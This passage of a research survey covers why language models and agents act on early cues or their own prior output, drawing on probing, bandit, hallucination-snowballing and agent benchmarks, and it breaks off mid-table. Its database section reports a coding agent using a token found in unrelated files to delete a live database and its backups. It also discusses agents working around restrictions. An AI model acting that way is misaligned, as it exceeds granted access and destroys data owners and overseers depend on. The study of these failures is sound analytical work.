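The probe's accuracy at each layer hints at which explanation is right but doesn't settle it. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was already 82.0% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, then hardly improved. The earliest layers tend to reflect local wording, so this early plateau fits the wording explanation. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose slowly from 80.0% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, which looks more like gradual computation by the model.

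Even so, lack of information can't easily explain all of Qwen3-14B's mistakes. It got 23.8% of its answers wrong when a constraint applied, while the probe misclassified about 11 of the 200 prompts. Even if all 11 were prompts with a constraint, more than half of the wrong answers came on prompts that the probe classified correctly. The model answered those prompts wrongly even though its activations distinguished them from the other prompts, whether by representing the constraint or only the words that implied it.

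Li and colleagues measured how strongly the information affected the decision by correlating the probe's reading with the model's preference for the right answer over the tempting one. At the layers where the probes worked best, the correlation was only 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both are below the 0.30 they had required, though the correlation at GPT-OSS-20B's best single layer was 0.302. The weak correlation may not mean much. If the right answer is the constrained action on one kind of prompt and the tempting action on the other, a model that used the constraint perfectly would prefer the right answer equally on both, so the probe's reading would differ between the two kinds without predicting that preference.

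The patching experiment tests the effect more directly. Each of its 100 scenarios had an original prompt that only implied the constraint and a donor prompt that stated it outright. The researchers replaced the activations at the original prompt's last token with those from the donor's last token, then measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer, in nats.

| Model | Recipient prompt | Before patching | After patching | Change |
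|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint implied | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint implied | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

A rise of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 590. At the average starting point, that would raise its probability from 80% to more than 99.9%. Something in the donor's activations clearly had a strong effect on the choice in Qwen3-14B.

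The patch may have carried something other than the constraint. It replaced the last token's entire state at a fairly late layer, and by then the donor's activations may already have held a nearly finished answer. The small change on prompts without the constraint is evidence against a simple transplant of the answer. But it is also hard to reconcile with a transplant of the constraint, which should have moved the model towards the constrained action on those prompts too. The patch's effect depended on the rest of the prompt. Exchanging donors between scenarios would help to separate these explanations. The paper mentions such a control but gives no results from it.

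Li and colleagues interpret the missing effect in GPT-OSS-20B as a failure of routing, in which the constraint is present but does not affect the decision. A simpler possibility is that the patch, made in one place before any reasoning, came before the model had formed a decision that it could change. The model's preferences at the last token of the prompt were tiny even before the patch, and in the grid experiments it usually settled on a move only after writing hundreds of tokens.

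### How firm an early lean is

GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move could often be changed partway through its reasoning, which suggests that it had not fixed its decision in advance. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, claiming that its second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, its preference switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

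When they also gave the model partial reasoning from a different decision, it put an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had made for the actual prompt. Steering the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. (Esakkiraja and colleagues had far more success, but they steered at every token.) In this model, the content of the reasoning influenced the action much more than the activation edits the researchers tried.

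The early signal was strongest on the anachronism questions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, where probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the models wrote anything. Even so, when the researchers replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of those answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in most combinations of model and task. The models mostly did not need the reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning could still change them.

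The evidence therefore supports an early lean that reasoning can still reverse, not a fixed decision. It comes from small open models, and nobody has shown that the largest commercial models behave the same way. Even a weak lean can determine the answer if the reasoning never challenges it. In one of Jo's examples, Qwen3-8B weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and came close to the decisive fact only once, writing, "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." It never worked out where the car was, and it recommended walking.

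## When the system's own output becomes the cue

In the grid experiments, adding one sentence to GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished reasoning often changed its preferred move. The researchers wrote that sentence, but in a long task much of a model's input is its own earlier output, because each token it generates and each action it takes as an agent is added to the input. An early choice therefore becomes evidence about what should come next. In ordinary text, the beginning is a good guide to the rest, so a model trained to continue text tends to continue as it began, even if it began badly.

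Suppose a model has to choose between A and B five times, with only a slight initial lean towards A, and each choice adds 0.5 to the log-odds of making the same choice again:

log-odds of A = 0.2 + 0.5 × (earlier A choices − earlier B choices)

The model first chooses A with a probability of 55%. After one A, the probability of another is 67%, and further A's raise it to 77%, 85% and 90%. In a run that starts with B, repeating B also becomes more likely, though the probability rises more slowly. The model learns nothing about A or B during a run. Even so, it makes the same choice all five times in about a third of runs, compared with 7% if earlier choices had no influence.

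### Ten buttons and fifty presses

Real choices usually bring some feedback, and a bandit task tests how well a learner uses it. The player faces several buttons, each of which pays random rewards around its own fixed average, and has to find out which pays best. Pressing the best button so far earns a reward now, but pressing another might reveal a better one. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances the two by giving a bonus to buttons the player knows little about:

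score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The rule always picks the button with the highest score. Suppose there are two buttons and 11 presses so far. The first has an average reward of 0.8 over seven presses, so it scores 0.8 + 0.83 = 1.63. The second has an average reward of 0.6 over four presses but scores 0.6 + 1.10 = 1.70, so the rule picks it. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

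Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave bandit tasks to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each game lasted 50 presses, and the prompt listed the earlier presses and their rewards. Agents also explore little in open-ended tasks, but those cases are complicated by planning and memory, which bandit tasks mostly leave out.

With written reasoning, the 2B model tried 40% of the ten buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without it, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and went back to the best one they had found. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, which means favouring the best of the few options tried so far. Greediness depended partly on how the options were labelled. When they had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of them.

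Unlike greediness, which follows the rewards, frequency bias is the tendency to choose whichever action appears most often in the context, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, the researchers built histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. They counted a choice as frequency bias only if a different button had a better reward record. The 2B model chose the repeated button 96% of the time and the 27B model only 14%, but the larger model was greedy instead.

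### Knowing the rule and pressing another button

The researchers then asked the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the reasoning was correct, the model took the greedy action in 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the optimal one in only 21%. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. It resembles the belief-action gap in the grid experiments, except that here the model writes the knowledge in its output, so researchers don't have to infer it from activations.

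Reaching 87% didn't require much skill at arithmetic, because the researchers accepted the reasoning if the highest score went to the right button, and any untried button automatically gets the highest score. In the printed example, the model gets some of the sums wrong but correctly gives the untried buttons infinite scores, then writes, "We'll explore these later". If anything, this makes the failure to press them stranger. The written calculation often didn't affect the action, so it doesn't count as a deliberative check.

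Schmied and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the 2B and 9B models on their own written reasoning, with rewards from the game. After training, both models lost less reward relative to the best button. The 2B model's coverage of the ten buttons fell at first but ended 12% higher than before training. The same model's share of frequency-biased choices fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but the bias remained high with many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues also claim that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap in the 27B model and reported training results for the two smaller models.

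Exploration still fell short of UCB after training. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Making the model try every button at the start helped most, and brought the 27B model close to UCB's performance. The models could evidently choose well once they had the information, but didn't explore enough to get it. These results come from one family of models that was already old in 2025, and Schmied and colleagues consider 50 presses too few for their 20-button games.

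### A preference out of nothing

A model's preference can also harden when both options are equally good. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times per run, with 200 runs per condition. In one condition, both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time. The models could answer with only a single token, so they could not reason in writing.

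On the first trial, the models almost always chose X, the planet named first. With the least random sampling, between 90% and 97% of runs then ended up with at least 80% of choices on one planet. People in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly on average, but that average could include individuals who mostly chose one planet, so the variation between runs is more informative. The share of choices going to X had a spread of 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.18 for people (apparently standard deviations).

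Option order led nearly every run to begin with X, but it did not determine where the models ended up. Gemini 2.5 made 39% of its choices on Y under the same sampling, and DeepSeek made half of its choices there under a slightly more random setting, so many runs must have moved to Y and stayed. Early luck probably decided which planet a run settled on. In the invented example, too, a lean favours one option but feedback can lock in either.

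Wang and colleagues explain this with a standard learning formula, in which each result adjusts a planet's estimated value and the difference between the two values sets the odds of choosing each. The models' fitted learning rates were low, and the number that controls how strictly they follow the higher value was practically at 5, the maximum the researchers allowed. But even 5 looks too low. If finding gold counts as 1 and finding nothing as 0, a planet that pays a quarter of the time is worth about 0.25. The formula would then choose it over a planet worth zero with a probability of

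1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 78%

Yet under the strictest sampling, the models repeated their choice after 91% to 97% of losses. A higher maximum might fix the fit, or the models may have been partly just repeating themselves, as in frequency bias. The paper suggests adding a term for such perseveration but doesn't test one.

This rigidity did not reduce the models' winnings when both planets yielded gold equally often. When X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, it was close to ideal. With the least random sampling, Gemini 2.5 found gold 74 times in 100, and always choosing X would yield about 75. More random sampling made it switch more often, but not more sensibly. At the highest setting, it switched after about a third of its wins and found gold only 50 times. Rigidity would probably reduce winnings if the better planet changed halfway through, but the experiment did not test this.

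### Errors that breed errors

The repeated item can also be a mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working, such as whether a number is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and when that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

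ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false supporting claims in a separate session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so ignorance doesn't easily explain those claims. The models seem to have made them to support a "Yes" or "No" they had already given. The percentages may overstate this ability to recognise errors, because the right response to every follow-up question was to reject the claim, and a model inclined to say no would also score well. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers, but most of the remaining ones still contained a snowballed claim.

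Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same pattern in long factual answers from newer open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim that followed a false one was 1.08 times as likely to be false as a claim that followed a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was still less likely to make a false claim in either case. After a true claim, the chance of a false one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. After a false claim, it was 80% in the smallest model and about 50% (0.29 × 1.71) in the larger one. Some of the association may come from the subject matter, because neighbouring claims can concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed true and false claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

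### Rewriting the model's past

An experiment can separate the effect of a model's earlier errors from the difficulty of the task by editing the history of its previous turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one wrong total did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

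The fall in accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When every past answer was correct, any drop from first-turn accuracy could only come from length. Since the length stayed the same, any further drop as they added errors had to come from the errors.

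Both effects appeared. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, so size had largely solved the length problem. But their accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, including the mistakes, through the same ability that lets it learn a task from correct examples in its prompt. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect, which fits this explanation.

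They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% in one, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on reading alone and did not test them by editing the agents' histories. An agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier output, or it may be failing to come up with an alternative.

### Do reasoning models escape?

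When keeping running totals, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every past answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not have this effect, so writing out steps is not enough. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may train the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or removing the old reasoning from the context may let them start each turn afresh.

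The escape is less complete when the earlier mistake is a whole attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to verify each before writing a new solution. The table shows percentage accuracy on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
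|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

The strongest models lost little, and with only ten problems, some of their small drops could be chance. The open models lost a lot, including Qwen3-32B, whose family had ignored a history full of wrong totals. This is probably because a draft solution looks more useful than old totals. A model can work out a running total without its earlier answers, but a draft suggests a way to solve a hard problem, and the prompt asks the model to read it closely.

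Accuracy dropped on most tasks even when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as incorrect. Cheng and colleagues also compared solutions to an arithmetic puzzle and found that new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without one. Some models largely recovered their accuracy when their own verification rejected the draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

Most of these drafts came from other models, so the results concern errors in the context generally, not a model's own errors specifically. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined. A majority vote among independent attempts improved accuracy.

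### When the earlier answer is worth keeping

A model needs to use its earlier output in a long task. Otherwise, it would rename variables halfway through a program and abandon sound plans. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance, so relying on earlier text can help or harm depending on what the text contains. Repetition is harmful when the earlier output is wrong or no longer applies. Researchers can identify harmful repetition by running the same request with correct past output, with past output that contains errors, and with no past output. The last version shows whether the model needed its earlier output.

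Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed or shortened the assistant's replies in real conversations and had GPT-5 judge the next response. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as the full text, and sometimes better. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly. These replies came from the chat logs, not necessarily from the model under test. When the researchers used the model's own replies instead, removing them often made little difference.

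In one conversation, a user who had received code for a data-plotting method called UMAP asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote correct code when it couldn't see its earlier code, but when it could, it carried over a distance setting from the UMAP version and introduced a bug. In another conversation, a user who had asked for references complained, "The second one is not working," and the model needed to see the list it had given to answer. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict, for each new message, whether the model should see its earlier replies.

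## Agents that act before they look

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chat assistant's, and some go unnoticed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes clean failures, where the action has no effect, from silent failures, where it has an effect the agent didn't intend. The agent can try again after a clean failure, but after a silent one it may carry on without noticing the damage.

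An agent can look things up or ask, so more facts count as available to it, and failing to look can be as much a fault as ignoring something in the prompt. But a fact the agent read a minute ago may no longer be true.

### What a look is worth

A person solving a Rubik's Cube can turn one face, which changes the puzzle, or rotate the whole cube, which changes only what they can see. Cognitive scientists call turning the face a pragmatic action and rotating the cube an epistemic action, one that improves the evidence for a later choice. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. An agent can acquire missing evidence by searching or asking. It can transform evidence it already has, for instance by breaking a total into its parts. It can also probe, such as by building a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity. More reasoning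 cannot replace these actions, because thinking about the visible faces of a cube does not reveal the colours on the hidden ones.

Looking has a cost too, and decision theory has a standard rule for when to pay it:

net value of looking = (expected result after looking) − (expected result of acting now) − (cost of looking)

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested four models on a choice of this kind. Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system at once or inspect optional safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Let p be the stated probability of a problem and c the cost of inspecting. If every problem would cause a failure, the choice comes down to:

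deploy at once: 100(1 − p) − 150p

inspect, and halt if there is a problem: 100(1 − p) − c

net value of inspecting: 150p − c

Inspecting is therefore worth up to 15 points when p is 10% and up to 105 when p is 70%. The main costs of inspecting were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. Going by the points alone, raising p from 10% to 70% should change the decision from skipping to inspecting when the cost is 30 or 60 points.

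Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in about 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that had room to increase. Severity mattered far more. In o3, inspection rose from 15% when the problem would be negligible to 89% when it would be serious. This response to severity may be reasonable, since a sensible reader might doubt that a negligible problem would really lead to a 150-point loss.

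Some of the skipping was also reasonable. Spending 60 points to guard against a 10% risk is not worthwhile under these terms, and a model that declines for that reason has made a considered decision. Nearly all of the models' explanations weighed expected gains and losses, which suggests that they decided this way. But when Tafveez raised the probability to 70% in cases where a model had skipped, o3 changed its decision in 9% of them, GPT-5.5 in 19%, Sonnet in 30% and Opus in 66%. Removing the cost changed it in 91% to 100%. The cost of looking strongly affected the decision, while the probability the models cited often had little effect. These were hypothetical choices, though, with no real system to deploy.

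### Acting before the evidence is complete

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured premature action by agents that used tools to read and change records in simulated workplaces and homes. If a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, for example, the agent should find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. An agent that skips these steps may still refund the right amount, so a program checked both the outcome and what the agent had read before acting. Reading the amount of a different charge did not count, even if the two amounts matched.

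The researchers tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop). The table shows each model in the harness associated with its own family. The first two columns of figures come from 131 tasks that called for exactly one action, and the last from 175 tasks where the agent had to investigate and then leave things alone.

| Model and harness | Acted before the evidence was complete | Succeeded when it acted with complete evidence | Stopped investigating too early on no-action tasks |
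|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 38.8% | 100.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 45.8% | 97.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 38.9% | 100.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 37.3% | 97.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 66.9% | 97.7% | 62.9% |

The agents were good at carrying out an action once they had the evidence. Premature action accounted for nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures on the single-action tasks in this harness. The rates of premature action don't measure harm, because a refund issued too early may still have been due. They also depend on the researchers' list of required evidence, which the agents never saw. A less demanding list would produce lower rates.

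The agents investigated too little in both sets of tasks, and the no-action tasks suggest that a general eagerness to act is not the main problem. In the same harnesses, early stopping and success together account for 84% to 98% of the results on these tasks, leaving about 2% to 16% for all other failures, including acting when no action was due. The agents mostly left things alone when they should have, but often without finding out why no action was needed.

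Changing the harness can replace one of these errors with another. On the single-action tasks, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs in the ZCode harness and 29% in Inspect. But it failed to act at all in 1% of runs in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its overall failure rate was about the same in both.

Lin and colleagues also changed one fact in the test while keeping the request the same. In 43 single-action tasks, they made one decisive record unavailable to agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. The rate of acting fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, although not necessarily before acting. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers instead altered a record so that it ruled the action out, and the rate of acting fell by 55 to 70 percentage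 points. These agents therefore seem more likely to hold back when a record rules out the action than when the record that would support it is missing.

A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, and neither did a note of urgency. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester claimed that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory (6 to 10 of the 43 tasks, compared with 20 to 23 without the claim). Perhaps the claim drew their attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked.

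### Thin exploration

In some tasks an agent has to explore without knowing which fact it needs. The bandit games described earlier, where models soon went back to the best button they had found, are a simple example. In Little Alchemy 2, a richer example, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to discover new ones, up to 720 in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so random guessing becomes less effective as the collection grows.

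In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four models 500 attempts per game and compared them with records from 29,493 human players. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements on average. People discovered 42, GPT-4o 35, and two Llama 3.1 models 25 and 9. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average in a follow-up.

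The human average probably understates what people can do. The players made about 4.7 million attempts in total, an average of 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before 500. GPT-4o and the Llama models did worse than people despite having more attempts than most players made. Part of o1's large lead over people may come from playing for longer.

Pan and colleagues distinguished two ways of choosing what to combine. A player can favour elements they have seldom used, which reduces uncertainty, or elements that open up many further combinations, which the researchers call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements in the game and "alien" to only one. GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly favoured seldom-used elements and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. More random sampling made the models try more new pairs, but it did not make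 them choose more promising ones.

To find out why, the researchers examined the activations of the larger Llama model with sparse autoencoders. The feature that best predicted the model's choice was at layer 1, and the one that best matched uncertainty was at layer 2. The one that best matched empowerment was at layer 72 of 80. They conclude that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has computed the longer-term value of its options.

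The layer numbers only weakly support that conclusion. A transformer produces its answer after the last layer, so information at layer 72 can still affect the choice. It evidently did here, because the model relied on empowerment even less when the researchers switched off the empowerment feature. A feature at layer 1 might predict the choice just because the model prefers seldom-used elements, which are easy to identify from the history in the prompt. A safer conclusion is that longer-term value was present in the network but had little influence. The analysis also covers only Llama models, so it cannot explain why o1 did better.

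Reasoning seems to help a model, but how it reasons matters. When Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, reflect and avoid repeating itself, its average rose from 35 to 43 elements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with newer models. The closest study is *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which compared people with models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models chose goals differently from people, but the task was not Little Alchemy and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning effort in the main comparison, so the study does not show whether a newer reasoning model would explore too little in that game.

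In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) measured how much newer models gather information before they move. Their agents played a grid game in which they had to collect three keys and open a door but could see only nearby cells. Two actions used energy to gather information. SCAN widened the view for one step, and MEASURE revealed hidden cells nearby. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring at the start and then mainly moved. Qwen3-235B, with thinking switched off, hardly scanned or measured at all and used its early energy on interactions. It won one of 50 games on the smallest grid and none on the two larger ones, while the other models won between 22% and 50%.

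This comparison doesn't establish why Qwen3 lost, because Qwen3 differs from the other models in more than how much it looks. Among the other four, looking more did not always mean winning more. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on and used the fewest steps in the games it won, but it won less often than GPT-5.2 on two of the three grid sizes. Luck also affected the results, because some tiles had hidden effects and could produce either a key or a hazard.

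### When the facts change after the look

An agent can look carefully and still act on outdated information. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed after the agent read them but before it acted. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 while the agent is deciding, but $700 by the time it clicks "buy". Other tests moved a button or let a one-time password expire. Every agent failed on at least one of the three types of change.

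An agent that clicks at screen coordinates hits whatever is there when the click lands, which may be an advertisement that has just loaded. An agent that identifies the button in the page's code usually hits the right button or nothing. Identifying the button does not help with the ticket, because the button is the same and only the price has changed.

In these cases the agent may well have checked the action against the facts, but too early. More deliberation can make this worse, because a model may take several seconds to plan and the page can change during that time. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the browser record changes during planning and cancel the action if it found any. This reduced the time in which a change could go undetected to roughly a tenth of a second. However, the rule could also cancel a good action because of an irrelevant advertisement elsewhere on the page.

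Similar gaps occur outside the browser. tianpan.co's *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents* (2026) describes a coding tool that shows the user a proposed edit and, after approval, saves it without rereading the file. If somebody has changed the file in the meantime, the tool silently overwrites the newer version. The user's approval doesn't prevent this, because it was based on the old version.

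Agents also have trouble judging when information has become too old to trust. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) compared models' decisions about using tools with people's sense of elapsed time. Even when given timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalised measure of agreement.

The timing of a check determines which of these errors it can catch. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes checks on a complete plan before any of it runs, checks on each action just before it runs, and reviews of the record afterwards. Checking the whole plan can reveal a dangerous later step, but the facts used in the check may be out of date by the time the agent reaches that step. Checking each action can use current facts but cannot cover steps the agent has not yet planned, and a review afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

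A check after an action can still prevent a second mistake. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent may pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes reading the system's state after each action to see whether it took effect. The result can be "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is included because some systems take time to show a change, and treating it as "false" could trigger the duplicate payment.

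### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, erased the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

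*AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reproduces a report that the agent ran into a credential mismatch while doing routine work in staging, an environment meant for testing. This obstacle seems to have been the cue it acted on. Botcrawl, relaying Crane's account, adds that the agent searched files unrelated to its task, found an access token for Railway and used it to delete the wrong storage volume.

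The agent could have stopped to ask, and it could probably have looked up what the volume contained. The systems around it offered little protection. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that the tokens gave broad access. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Early reports described months of lost data, but another report in the AI Incident Database mentions a "happy ending" after Railway stepped in, so the permanent loss was probably smaller.

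These reports rely heavily on Crane, who had reason to stress the failings of his suppliers. In his post, he also says that the agent "confessed in writing". In the Replit case of July 2025, a coding agent that had deleted a database similarly wrote later that it had "panicked". Neither statement is good evidence of what caused the deletion. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from a context that contains the deletion and the user's demand for an account of it, so it is likely to admit panic or carelessness whatever happened inside the network.

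The log from before the deletion is better evidence, since it would show what the agent had read about the volume. Rerunning the task in a harmless copy of the system, with the volume clearly marked as live data, would be better still. If the agent left the volume alone, it had probably deleted the original because it had not found out that it held live data. If it deleted the marked volume too, that knowledge would not have been enough to stop it, and the case would fit the definition of acting on a cue without a check.

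The PocketOS deletion also differs from the premature actions that Lin and colleagues counted. In their single-action tasks, the agents took a required action too soon, whereas nobody had asked for a volume to be deleted. An unrequested action is not necessarily a planned violation. An agent that was deliberately working around a restriction might try other routes after a refusal or hide what it had done. Using a token from unrelated files partly fits this pattern, but the reports describe a short sequence of steps to clear an obstacle, not a sustained effort to evade control. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because making an agent gather more information may prevent a careless deletion but could help an agent that is deliberately evading a restriction.

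## How the behaviour is detected

An assistant may recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or only because driving is the cautious choice. A question where the car isn't needed will show which, since both reasons lead to the same answer when it is. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, an assistant that took the car into account will recommend walking, while one with a fixed preference for driving will still recommend driving.

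Li and colleagues built this comparison into CORE-100, the set of 100 paired everyday scenarios that their human raters judged.

### One hundred pairs

Every scenario in CORE-100 offers two actions, one that the cue favours and one that the constraint requires. The researchers removed the constraint by changing one fact and left the goal, the question and the options alone. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. The two versions never differ in length by more than two words, because any difference besides the changed fact could also change the answer. HOB, the same group's larger benchmark, also had rewritten prompts, but they differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs would have met the CORE-100 standard.

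Each scenario also has two versions with an added clause. In one, the clause states the constraint outright ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"). In the other, the clause is irrelevant but similar in length, structure and position ("the couch has a light gray fabric cover"). If only the clause stating the constraint improves the answers, the improvement comes from its meaning and not from the extra words.

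The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios and kept those that passed the four-out-of-five agreement rule described earlier. Nobody rated two versions of the same scenario in one round, and raters could answer "both", "depends" or "neither" instead of picking an action. Two auditors compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers had planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5 but lowered this to 3 after seeing the ratings, so some prompts read a little stiffly. They finalised the scenarios before testing any model on them.

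They then gave every version to each of ten models seven times. The models had to answer A or B, and a short program extracted the letter.

### Selectivity

Let pA be the share of answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint applies, and pR the share that choose it when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity, S, is the difference, and balanced accuracy puts it on the scale of an ordinary test score:

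S = pA − pR

balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A system that always chooses the constrained action has pA = 1 and pR = 1. It answers every question with a constraint correctly, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. A system that always follows the cue also has a selectivity of 0. So does one that always picks option A, because each scenario lists its options in the same order in both versions.

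Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81. Testing GPT-5.4 only on questions with a constraint would have given an accuracy of 92%.

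| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
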